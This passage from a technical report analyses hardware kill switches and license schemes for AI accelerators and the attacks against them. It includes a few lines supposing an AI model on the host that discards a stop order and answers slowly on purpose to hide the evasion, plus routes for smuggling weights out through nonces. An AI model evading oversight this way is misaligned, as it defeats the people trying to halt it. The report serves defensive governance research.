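| *WEPWAWET-CORE* (ML-DSA) | Public | 214,186 | 0.7 milliseconds at 300 MHz |
| Caliptra (ECDSA) | Public | 1,223,938 | 3.1 milliseconds at 400 MHz |

The public-key checks take roughly 160 to 890 times as many cycles as Forzani's. Ma and Forzani expect the check to cause most of the trigger's delay, but even three milliseconds is short compared with the time an official needs to approve an order.

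Size doesn't settle the choice either, because the circuits would take up very little of the chip. Petrie estimates that a checking block with a compact ECDSA circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, or half a millionth of the number in an H100. Signatures that resist quantum computers need more space. The CHIPS Alliance gives 0.11 square millimeters for a block that handles both these signatures and key exchange, or about 135 millionths of an H100's 814 square millimeters (calculated here). That block includes functions a kill switch would not need.

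An attacker can forge orders with a stolen secret key but not with a public one. In Forzani's design, a forger could also send an order with the counter's highest number, after which the chip would reject every genuine order.

An attacker may be able to learn a secret without altering the chip's circuits, because tiny variations in the chip's power consumption can reveal the numbers it is processing. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh demonstrated such an attack on a signing circuit from Caliptra in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. Designers can add defenses, but a circuit that only verifies signatures has no secret to leak. The CHIPS Alliance left signature verification out of its own leakage tests for that reason.

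Forzani's abstract does not specify whether chips share a secret key. If each chip has its own, an owner who wants to free 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys, and a saboteur needs access to each target chip. But the authority then has to guard a copy of every key. The keys for a million chips would take up only 32 megabytes, so a thief could copy them all onto a memory stick. Whoever puts the keys into the chips at the factory could also keep copies. Public keys avoid this risk because the factory never handles anything that can be used to sign an order.

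Petrie proposes building the public key permanently into the circuit to prevent tampering, but this also means the key can't be replaced if its signatures become forgeable. The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a future quantum computer could forge signatures for any older public key that devices still trust. A chip with a fixed key and an older signature method could not be repaired. ML-DSA would reduce this risk but require a larger circuit.

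If a chip's owner may resist the switch, a public key is the better choice, because the owner has years of physical access and a reason to extract a secret. Forzani's approach makes more sense when the adversary is the AI model and the owner wants the switch to work, though each chip should still have its own key.

### If the message never reaches memory

The module reacts only to what crosses the memory bus. If an order does not cross it, the chip's speed does not change, so the chip keeps running at full speed if a stop order is lost and stays throttled if a release order is lost.

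Software cannot see the module, but software on an ordinary server puts the message into the GPU's memory, so an AI model in control of the host could discard the message before it gets there. A separate device in the server could write to the GPU's memory without the operating system's help. That would make the message harder for the model to block, though the owner could still unplug the device.

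The abstract mentions no receipt either. The monitor could instead measure how fast the model answers, since a throttled chip should produce text more slowly. This would catch an ordinary failure to throttle, but a model that had blocked the order could answer slowly on purpose and use the spare capacity for something else.

The module could throttle the chip whenever it stopped receiving an authenticated "keep running" message, which the monitor might send every minute. Over five years that comes to about 2.6 million messages, far too many for a permanent counter that uses one antifuse per message. Having the chip generate a fresh nonce for each message, as in Petrie's licenses, would avoid the permanent counter, but the module would then need a way to send the nonce out, and Forzani's can only receive messages.

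## Licenses checked by a chip's firmware

Forzani's module leaves a chip at full speed if somebody blocks the order. Two reports from January 2024 had already proposed licenses, which avoid this problem. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers called them operating licenses in *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ten days later the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, which calls the idea offline licensing.

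Both reports dealt with US export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful accelerators to certain countries. These rules can stop a sale, but they can't affect how a smuggled chip runs. A license would extend control past the sale, because an authority that learned of the smuggling could refuse to renew it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a milder form, in which a chip without a license can still do a basic set of safe tasks.

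CNAS compares operating licenses to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. O'Gara and colleagues cite a hardware example, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses before using certain functions of a chip. In a critical blog post, struct (2024) likens both reports' proposals to digital rights management, the locks that film and game companies put on their products. This comparison is closer because operating licenses, like those locks, have to work even when the device's owner tries to bypass them.

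### What the chip counts and checks

The RAND team's list of things a meter could count, as O'Gara and colleagues report it, includes running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory. What the meter counts determines which work a license limits. Counting traffic between chips would mainly restrict jobs that run on many chips at once, while counting energy would restrict all work. The throttling could also be selective. For example, it could slow only memory transfers, which is close to what the Princeton circuits do.

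*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that existing chips might be able to run. The whole mechanism is in firmware, so a manufacturer could add it to chips already in use through an update. It measures use by counting clock cycles, which every accelerator can do. Cycle counts track running time closely enough for a regulation to refer to them, and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. Petrie thinks the change would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limit NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not need to work out what kind of program is running.

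A license in this design is a small signed file that contains the chip's device ID, a license ID, and an allowance. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10¹⁵ clock cycles.

1. The chip starts up and checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The firmware looks for an unused license in memory that keeps its contents without power.
3. It checks that the device ID matches the chip, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is the authority's.
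4. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID and then adds the allowance to the meter. If none passes, the chip reports that it has no license, asks for more, and refuses to compute.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The ID checks reject licenses that have already been used or were issued for other chips, just as they would reject a repeated stop order or one meant for another chip. The allowance check mainly protects against the authority's own mistakes, since a forger who could sign a license would choose a plausible number.

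In step 4, Petrie has the chip record the ID before adding the allowance, so an owner who interrupts it between the two loses the license without gaining the allowance. If the chip added the allowance first, the owner could interrupt it before it recorded the ID and use the same license again.

The authority's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. But someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could replace the authority's key with another.

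With this simple design, the owner loses whatever remains of the chip's allowance whenever the power goes off. To preserve the allowance, the chip would need memory that only it could rewrite. Otherwise an owner could copy the memory while the allowance was high and restore it later.

### Why blocking no longer helps the evader

This procedure does not require a network connection. Petrie suggests that the owner of a disconnected chip could collect its device ID and send it to the authority by email or through a web page. If the authority approves the owner, it signs the licenses and returns them. The manufacturer could distribute them from its existing servers, but Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a license, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also says that licensing would work on isolated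 machines, with people renewing licenses manually where necessary.

The license files can travel by any route, trusted or not. Someone who intercepts a license learns that a particular chip exists and has permission to run, but can't use the file on another chip. Blocking a license only makes the chip halt sooner, so even an owner who wants to evade the authority has to let licenses through.

Deception is the easier way around this part of the system. A license identifies a chip but not its location, so a front company could apply for a license for a chip it had already shipped to a banned buyer, then forward the file. The chip would accept the license because it is genuine. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to catch this. If inspectors find chips missing, the authority stops licensing them.

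The authority can also use renewals to check whether the owner has kept to agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests making each renewal depend on evidence of compliance produced by monitoring software. An owner who withheld the evidence would not receive a new license.

### Attacks on the firmware, the record and the meter

An attacker who can't forge a license or benefit from blocking one can still attack the chip itself. Petrie prioritizes attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

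| Attack | Effect if it works | Petrie's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Loading altered or older firmware | The chip no longer asks for licenses | Signature check at start-up, and a minimum version number that can only rise |
| Reusing a license | One license pays for unlimited work | A lasting record of used license IDs |
| Copying a license to other chips | One license runs thousands of chips | A device ID that is very hard to change |
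| Tampering with the meter | The chip does more work than it counts | Several readings; if they disagree, the chip discards its allowance |
| Avoiding the usage check | The chip runs on after the meter reaches zero | Tying the check to operations that every program needs often |
| Disabling the halt | The chip runs on after the meter reaches zero | None in general, since it depends on how the chip halts |
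| Stockpiling licenses | The chip runs on after the authority stops issuing them | Proof that the chip has used its old licenses before it gets new ones |

Older firmware is a problem because it carries a genuine signature but has no licensing code. Suppose version 5 introduces licensing. Once a chip's minimum version is set to 5, it will not start with version 4. The factory can set the minimum on new chips, but the owner has to set it on chips already sold. The authority then needs an attestation from the chip to confirm that the owner has done so.

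Suppose version 6 has a flaw that lets owners skip the license check, and version 7 fixes it. A chip whose minimum is still 5 or 6 can run version 6 indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing each version thoroughly before release and telling owners to raise the minimum when a flaw is found, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw will ignore the request. The authority could refuse licenses to chips that have not moved to version 7. That would push honest owners to update quickly, but it would not affect a chip that no longer needs a license. A single bad release could therefore let every chip able to load it run without a license, at almost no cost per chip, which makes it a more serious danger than any attack that requires a laboratory.

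The defense against reusing licenses depends on where the chip stores its record of them. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite from outside. The chip could sign the record to prevent editing, but the owner could still carry out a replay attack by restoring an earlier copy with a genuine signature. Petrie prefers to use spare eFuses, which, like antifuses, can change only once. Chips already use eFuses to store the minimum firmware version.

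Two of the countermeasures, proof of the firmware version and proof of used licenses, rely on reports that the chip signs with its own private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that NVIDIA's H100 has such a key, but that it is unclear how well the chip protects it. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. They are concerned about faked location reports, but an owner who extracted the key could also fake a report that the chip had updated its firmware or used up its licenses.

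Attackers can also target the start-up check physically. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common method is to disturb the chip's voltage during the check, which may cause an unprotected chip to accept altered firmware. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

The researcher who re-enabled disabled parts of NVIDIA mining cards, a different task on a different product, needed between one and 48 hours per card. At that rate, 10,000 cards would take one person between 5 and 240 years of full-time work (calculated here at 2,000 hours a year). A smuggler with a few employees might give up if the job required 240 years of labor, but the billion-dollar secret project assumed in Petrie's later design could afford the labor in either case.

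### How long a refusal takes to work

A license cannot be recalled, so the authority can only decline to issue the next one. How soon the chip halts depends on what it already holds. At the A100's top speed of 1.41 GHz, Petrie's example license lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds, or about 8.2 days.

This figure and the others in this part are calculated here because Petrie gives no clock speed. A chip with a faster clock would use up the license sooner. If the authority changes its mind just after a chip loads a license, the chip can run for another 8.2 days. Across a large group of chips that loaded their licenses at different times, the average would be about 4.1 days, and roughly an eighth of the chips would halt each day.

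Each stored license lets a chip run for another 8.2 days. An owner with ten in reserve could run for 90 days after the authority's last approval, long enough to finish a three-month training run that the authority wanted to stop. Petrie would therefore require proof that a chip has used its old licenses. But Petrie also wants chips to store several licenses so that an honest owner's work does not stop whenever one runs out, which conflicts with the aim of limiting the reserve. One license in reserve seems a reasonable compromise, since the chip would stop at most 16.4 days after the last approval. With none in reserve, a disconnected chip that waited, say, two days for each delivery would be idle about a fifth of the time.

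Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but fill up the record of used licenses faster. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in its eFuses. The figures in the table are calculated for a chip that runs continuously for five years and uses up one bit per license.

| Licenses the chip can record | How long each must last | Longest delay with one in reserve |
|---|---|---|
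| 10 | 183 days | 1 year |
| 50 | 37 days | 73 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 37 days |
| 500 | 3.7 days | 7.3 days |

Even Petrie's example license may be too short for some chips, because it would need room for about 220 records. Restarts use up this space faster, because a chip discards its allowance when it loses power and has to load a new license. A chip with room for 100 records that restarted once a day would fill it in 100 days. It could then accept no more licenses and would be useless even to a lawful owner. An adversary who could make someone else's chip restart repeatedly might be able to disable it this way.

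Petrie describes an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At start-up the chip sends out a nonce, and it accepts only a signed reply to that nonce as a license. The chip therefore doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses, and the owner can't stockpile them. The authority could make licenses as short-lived as it liked. However, every restart requires an exchange with the authority, which takes seconds over a network but perhaps days at an isolated site. For most data centers this method seems the better choice, and Petrie's 2025 design uses it.

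Short licenses also mean more work for the authority. O'Gara and colleagues ask how licensing could operate across hundreds of thousands of chips and how large each license should be. At 8.2 days per license, 100,000 chips running continuously would need about 4.4 million licenses a year, or more than eight a minute. Computers could easily sign that many, but officials could not examine each one, so in practice they would approve chip owners and let the signing run automatically until they stopped it.

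Whether a delay of days or weeks is acceptable depends on what the authority wants to prevent. Even long licenses could discourage smuggling, because a smuggled accelerator that stops working after a month is a poor purchase. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents offline licensing as a pause button for AI development, and a pause that takes full effect within 16 days could still interrupt most of a training run lasting several months. But licensing is far too slow to stop an AI model that is already doing harm, because a chip that has just loaded a license would run for another week before the authority's refusal took effect.

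### What today's chips support

Petrie claims that existing chips could do this, citing NVIDIA's product description for one version of the H100. The description lists verified start-up and rollback protection, and rollback protection requires some secure memory to hold the minimum version number. This supports Petrie's claim, but NVIDIA does not reveal how much of that memory is free, and the cut-off delay depends on the amount.

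The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, traffic between chips and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a determined opponent, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing "requires R&D", the same as off-switches. Ansari rates remote attestation with licenses more favorably, as a near-term option, if it only extends the security features that cloud companies already use. O'Gara and colleagues also describe research on hardware licensing for AI as nascent, although there is plenty of related work on verified start-up.

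Petrie was more optimistic in 2024, estimating three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within 12 months in the best case. Those estimates are now more than two years old, and Ansari's rating means no working prototype had appeared in the literature by 2026. Manufacturers' lack of cooperation may explain this better than technical difficulty. The chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot build the system alone, and NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches. Petrie hoped manufacturers would cooperate in exchange for permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

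Owners would have to cooperate too. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could require the update or approve future purchases more easily for owners who install it. Manufacturers could also tie it to the warranty. None of this would persuade somebody who already has a smuggled chip without the licensing firmware, so the system can only control chips that receive the firmware before they are smuggled.

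Even so, firmware can be deployed much sooner than new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new control hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on it to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work. CNAS proposed early firmware licenses as an extra precaution for chips already planned for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. That is a sensible use, since those chips would otherwise be exported with no control at all.

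Relying on firmware licenses to enforce a treaty between rival states would be much riskier. Scher and Thiergart want the mechanisms behind such a treaty to make violations at least a hundred times as costly, though they think weaker measures could help in combination. A firmware license check alone is unlikely to meet that standard. In a 2025 paper, Petrie calls the firmware version the fastest to deploy but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point, such as the start-up check.

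## License checks spread through the whole chip

The firmware design makes one check per chip, so an attacker who gets past it controls the whole chip. In September 2025, Petrie proposed a sturdier version that would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the parts of an accelerator that do the computing. Each block would need its own license and would shut down its piece of the chip if none arrived.

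Petrie rejected stop orders because they may never reach a hidden, disconnected chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats chip tracking as essential because authorities can't shut hardware down without knowing where it is. A security block works like a train's dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The authority can halt a chip it has lost track of by not answering the chip's requests.

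### One block, step by step

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero. A random number generator inside the block produces a 128-bit nonce.
2. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the license.
4. The controller passes each license to the block that asked for it. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits, and checks that the license matches its current nonce.
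5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it performs.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its job until another license arrives.

The job has to be simple but essential. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of an address and sends the data left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks might do addition. If these blocks stop, programs that depend on them fail.

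The owner can't reuse old licenses or save up new ones, as with the nonce version of licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. But an owner could stockpile allowance inside the chip. If a chip sat idle but powered on for 30 days and received a one-day license each day, it would accumulate 30 days' allowance. The design needs a limit on the allowance, but Petrie doesn't set one.

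A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip that produced it. The blocks in the main design hold no secrets, so they can't sign their requests. A company with approval for 1,000 chips could therefore leave them idle and send in nonces from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. With licenses alone, the authority can limit how many the company gets but not which chips use them. The chip could sign its requests with an attestation key, as some accelerators already can, but an owner who extracted that key could pass off smuggled chips as lawful ones. Petrie treats the question of whom to authorize as outside the paper's scope.

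### Could an old license fit a new nonce?

A block would accept an old license if it happened to draw the same nonce again. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day for five years. Those figures give

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² past licenses.

Petrie's total of 36 × 10¹² is about ten times too high. It would be right for chips with 10,000 blocks, so Petrie may have mixed up two versions of the design. The corrected total lowers the chance that a new nonce matches any past license from about 10⁻²⁵ to about 10⁻²⁶, so the conclusion stands. Even if an attacker could make a block draw a million nonces a second for a year, the chance of a match would be about 3 in 10 trillion (calculated here), and the match would unlock one block once.

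The quality of the random numbers matters much more. If a fault or an attack limited a generator to about a trillion different values (2⁴⁰), past licenses would cover nearly all of them. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every source.

### What 10,000 blocks would cost

The random number generator needs only about 70 transistors in one published design. The signature check takes up most of the block. Petrie allows 9,000 logic gates for it, at four transistors per gate, and rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

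This budget is probably too small. The 9,000 gates come from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), whose processor works with 163-bit numbers. *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), a US government standard, puts the strength of such a system at roughly half its bit length, or about 80 bits here. The standard no longer allows new signatures that weak and recommends at least 112 bits of strength. The weakness would be serious here because anyone who worked out the private key could issue licenses for every chip.

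Stronger signatures need larger circuits. A 192-bit signature processor by Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010) takes 11,686 gates. Extrapolating linearly from a 163-bit processor and this one gives about 18,000 gates, or 71,000 transistors, for a 256-bit version. This estimate is crude because the two processors differ in other ways. Ten thousand of the 256-bit processors would take up about 0.9 percent of an H100's transistors.

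Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors may not be enough once designers add defenses against power analysis and induced faults. Power analysis is less of a concern for Petrie's main design, which stores no secrets, but the fault detectors would still need room. Even if these additions doubled the size of each block, all the blocks together would take up less than 2 percent of the chip. A manufacturer could accept that or use fewer blocks.

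### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

Petrie's design aims to reverse the usual advantage of attackers in computer security, who need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can disable a block without damaging the circuits around it 999 times out of 1,000. If the chip has 10,000 blocks, the chance of disabling all of them this way is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

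Spreading the checks across the chip also increases the labor needed to remove them. A well-equipped laboratory can edit a chip's wiring with a focused ion beam, but the most advanced chips have features too fine for the common versions of this tool to resolve. Petrie proposes making edits riskier by putting the security transistors right beside the logic they control, and by giving each block several counters that an attacker would have to change together. If each edit took an hour and each block needed only one (again illustrative), one person working full-time would need five years to unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks, and 50,000 years to unlock 10,000 such chips.

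These figures assume that the attacker has to disable every block. Petrie writes in one place that all of them must be disabled and in another that a majority would be enough. The true number depends on where the blocks are. A GPU contains many copies of the same core, and manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty cores switched off. Suppose the 10,000 blocks were divided evenly among 100 cores. An attacker who settled for ten cores, and so a tenth of the chip's normal power, would have to disable only 1,000 blocks, and the chance of success in the earlier example would rise to 37 percent. Blocks on parts that every core needs, such as the connections to main memory, would prevent this partial unlocking.

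The calculation also assumes that each block fails independently. A disturbance in the supply voltage can reach many blocks at once, so Petrie suggests that each block run its check at a random time and erase its allowance if it detects a disturbance. A mistake in the block's logic is worse because every copy contains it, and a stolen private key defeats every block that trusts it.

Ansari mainly objects that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A rival approach puts one security processor inside a hardened enclosure, which is easier to protect but brings back the single point of failure. Enclosures that resist the most capable states aren't ready either, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives estimates of 18 months to four years for leading firms to develop them. The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures as a possible addition.

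### Checking the layout and the factory

An attacker could avoid the blocks by rewriting a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path for computing or moving data. The auditors would need the complete design, which manufacturers guard closely. They would also have to be thorough, because an attacker could bypass thousands of blocks by using one good uncontrolled path.

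An audit of the design can't show whether the factory followed it, so Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design. If someone altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip (calculated here). If the factory altered the whole production run, every chip would contain the evidence.

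The inspectors still have to recognize the alteration. Chip designers assemble logic from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing. In all four, they found pairs of cells that look the same but do different jobs. Most pairs did opposite jobs, such as one cell supplying a constant 0 and the other a constant 1. The team used such pairs to design a back door that this kind of inspection would miss in a small processor.

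This is a serious problem for Petrie's blocks, whose public key is a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s. If engineers built the pattern from cells that look alike, inspectors might not notice that a factory had put in a different key. The problem was worst at 28 nanometers, the smallest generation that Dorschel and colleagues studied, and accelerators use much finer processes. However, their method identifies pairs of similar-looking cells in advance, so designers can leave those cells out with little drawback. More expensive imaging might also tell some of them apart. The team did not test whether electrical measurements would expose a swap.

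*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), a broader survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, concludes that no single check on chip production gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which draws on the survey, lists malicious circuits from outside suppliers among the threats and notes that nobody can patch them after deployment. Petrie sees an advantage in the fact that chip companies routinely buy circuits from other firms, because they could buy a security block the same way. But a hostile supplier could add a back door, which might make the blocks accept false licenses or let the supplier halt lawful chips without forging any message.

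### Blocks without random numbers, public keys or cryptography

Petrie recommends building several kinds of block into each chip, so that one discovery doesn't defeat them all.

One design replaces the random number with the block's ID and a counter stored in antifuses. This avoids having to prove that a random number generator is sound, and it ties each license to one block, which makes it harder to divert licenses to smuggled chips. Petrie's 2,000 antifuses per block leave about 175 to spare after five years of daily licenses. Each restart also uses up a license, so the spare antifuses allow about three restarts a month. The blocks would probably share the high-voltage source that changes the antifuses, so a fault in that source could affect many blocks at once. Predictable nonces also let the authority sign licenses in advance, which helps an isolated site but makes stockpiling possible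 again.

In another kind, each block shares a secret key with the authority and checks licenses with AES-256, a standard encryption method. Petrie wants these blocks partly to protect against quantum computers, and describes quantum-resistant signatures as still under review. That description was already partly out of date, because the US government had approved two quantum-resistant signature standards on August 13, 2024, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*. Shared-key blocks are still a useful precaution.

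Petrie's figure for the size of these blocks looks wrong. He gives 20 square micrometers for a protected AES circuit in a 40-nanometer process, which is enough for only a few dozen gates. The smallest AES circuit known to Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues, their own 128-bit version, needed 2,400. Basic protection against power analysis can raise that to about 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors. Ten thousand such circuits would still fit in about 0.3 percent of an H100, so Petrie is right that the chip has room for them. Leakage is a greater worry than size, because Moradi and colleagues found that some sophisticated attacks still worked after they added protection to their circuit. Every block should therefore have its own key.

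The last kind uses no cryptography at all. The factory stores 10,000 secret random bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. The block's nonce picks out 50 of these bits, and the license has to state them correctly. Each license gives away some of the secret, so Petrie would issue these licenses monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. At worst they would reveal 5,000 bits, half the total. An attacker who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would have to guess the rest:

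2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million combinations.

With a one-second delay per guess, trying every possibility would take a little over a year. A correct guess would let that block work for one more month.

The estimate overstates how much an attacker would learn, because random selections overlap. A hundred licenses would reveal about 3,900 different bits on average, not 5,000 (calculated here). But the estimate is too optimistic in treating every request as average, since some requests would by chance consist mostly of bits the attacker already knew. The block would therefore have to discard its nonce after a wrong answer and limit how often its holder could get a new one.

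Mixing different kinds of license checks makes the chip harder to unlock, since an attacker has to defeat each kind. But if every kind controls something essential, a design flaw in any one kind can halt a lawful owner's chip.

### A billion signatures per renewal

Each block has its own nonce, so each needs its own license. If 100,000 chips have 10,000 blocks each, the authority has to produce a billion signatures for every renewal. At 64 bytes per signature, that is 64 gigabytes. Each chip's share is only 640 kilobytes, so sending the licenses is easy. Quantum-resistant signatures are larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, according to Quijano-Nguyen on Intel's community site, so using it would bring the total to 2.4 terabytes. The totals in this part are this report's own calculations.

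Signing is the harder part. Daily renewal would take about 11,600 signatures a second, or a billion a day. Organizations often keep their most valuable keys on machines with no network connection and use them only rarely and under supervision, but a key that signs this often can't be protected this way. If one signing machine managed 1,000 signatures a second (an illustrative speed), the authority would need 12 of them running constantly. Each would hold a copy of the key or a share of it and take requests from outside.

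A single nonce for the whole chip would cut the work to 100,000 signatures, but every block would then depend on one random number generator. An attacker who made that generator repeat an old nonce could replay the matching license to all the blocks at once.

A hash tree, a well-known technique that Petrie doesn't discuss, would keep the nonces separate and still reduce the number of signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The authority's computers hash the nonces in pairs, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until one fingerprint is left. The authority signs only that one. Each block receives the signature and the fingerprints it needs to confirm that its own nonce went into the tree. For a billion nonces, each block needs 30 fingerprints of 32 bytes each.

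| What the authority signs | Signatures per renewal | Data sent to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each nonce, with ECDSA | 1 billion | 64 GB |
| Each nonce, with ML-DSA | 1 billion | 2.4 TB |
| One tree per chip, with ECDSA | 100,000 | 512 GB |
| One tree for all chips, with ECDSA | 1 | 1 TB |

With one tree for all the chips, officials could prevent theft of the key by keeping it offline in a vault and using it once a day. But they would be approving a billion random numbers (nonces) that no person could examine. An attacker who broke into the computer that compiled the list could add nonces from smuggled chips, and the officials would approve them unknowingly.

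Restarts are also a problem, because a restarted chip has no allowance and its new nonces aren't in yesterday's tree. If each of the 100,000 chips restarted once a month, more than 3,000 a day would be waiting for the next signing. Petrie's blocks can hold more than one public key, so a designer could add a second key that stays online and signs only short licenses, worth perhaps a day's work. Someone who stole the online key could still run chips by issuing one short license after another, unless the blocks limited how many they accepted in a row.

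The requests can also be a problem for the owner. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which may worry operators of data centers that are deliberately kept disconnected. That figure fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes, and the whole group of chips would send 16 gigabytes. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a chip with a back door could send out stolen data in place of nonces. At 16 gigabytes a day, the chips could send out a one-terabyte AI model in about two months. Counter-based nonces would prevent this, because the owner and the authority could both check that each number was the expected one.

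### When licenses stop arriving

Blocking a stop order usually helps one owner by keeping its chips running. Blocking licenses has the opposite effect and may reach much further, because an attack that disabled the authority's signing service would eventually halt every chip that relied on it.

Petrie's main remedy, licenses that last for days, gives people time to restore the connection, but how much time depends on when owners renew. For example, if a chip can hold up to seven days of work and owners renew only when the allowance is almost gone, some chips will have only hours left when an outage begins, and about a seventh of all chips will halt each day. If owners renew daily instead, every busy chip will have at least six days left. Daily renewal doesn't weaken the authority's control, because a chip can still run for at most seven days after the last approval, but it requires seven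 times as many licenses.

The allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so the busiest blocks would run out first. Lost licenses could also leave a few blocks short. If one license in a million were lost, about 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would miss at least one license at each renewal. The owner would have time to request the missing license again if the chip gave a warning. Without a warning, a single expired block might make a program produce wrong answers, which could harm a lawful user more than if the program simply stopped.

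A chip that loses power also loses its whole remaining allowance, however long its licenses were meant to last, so even a brief power cut during a network outage would halt it until new licenses arrived. Storms and accidents often cause both failures together, and a saboteur could cause them on purpose. A false alarm from a fault detector would have the same effect, because the block responds to an alarm by erasing its allowance.

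In those cases the owner needs Petrie's other remedy, a backup channel. A site with 10,000 chips would need 6.4 gigabytes of ordinary licenses, which a satellite link of 10 megabits a second could deliver in about an hour and a half. Licenses from a single tree for all chips would take almost a day to deliver. Hospitals and other users who can't wait that long would need a permanent exemption or a chip that slows down instead of stopping.

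### No chip yet

Nobody has reported building a chip with these blocks. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that no "red button" for AI existed. Petrie now leads compute security work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Oxford AIGI's page *James Petrie* lists hardware off-switches for accelerators among the institute's current projects.

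Building a full version would take several years and a leading chip designer's help. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the physical layout even though they take up little space. A small version would be much easier. Researchers could add a few dozen blocks to an open-source GPU such as Vortex, as Forzani did with a single module. This would test whether many blocks can request, receive and use up licenses without disrupting ordinary programs, but not whether the blocks resist physical attack.

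## Who can sign: shared authority and forged orders

Whoever holds the authority's private key controls Petrie's security blocks. If one government holds it, that government alone decides which chips run, and a thief who copies it can run any of them. The best-developed plan for dividing this power is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a first version, which grew out of an idea by David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Three longer reports followed in 2025.

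### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG puts each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which can check the work against a set of rules and cut off the accelerator's data or power if the work breaks them. The device can therefore detect some violations itself, such as a training run that exceeds a limit on computation. The authority can use licenses for decisions that depend on events elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* rejects stop orders, as Petrie does, because the owner controls what reaches the device.

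The rules are part of the processor's firmware, and only an update with enough approved signatures can change them. Each update expires after a set period, perhaps three months, and the chip then locks unless it has received a newer one. A license can also specify the oldest firmware version it works with. An owner who ignores a new rule therefore ends up with a chip that doesn't run.

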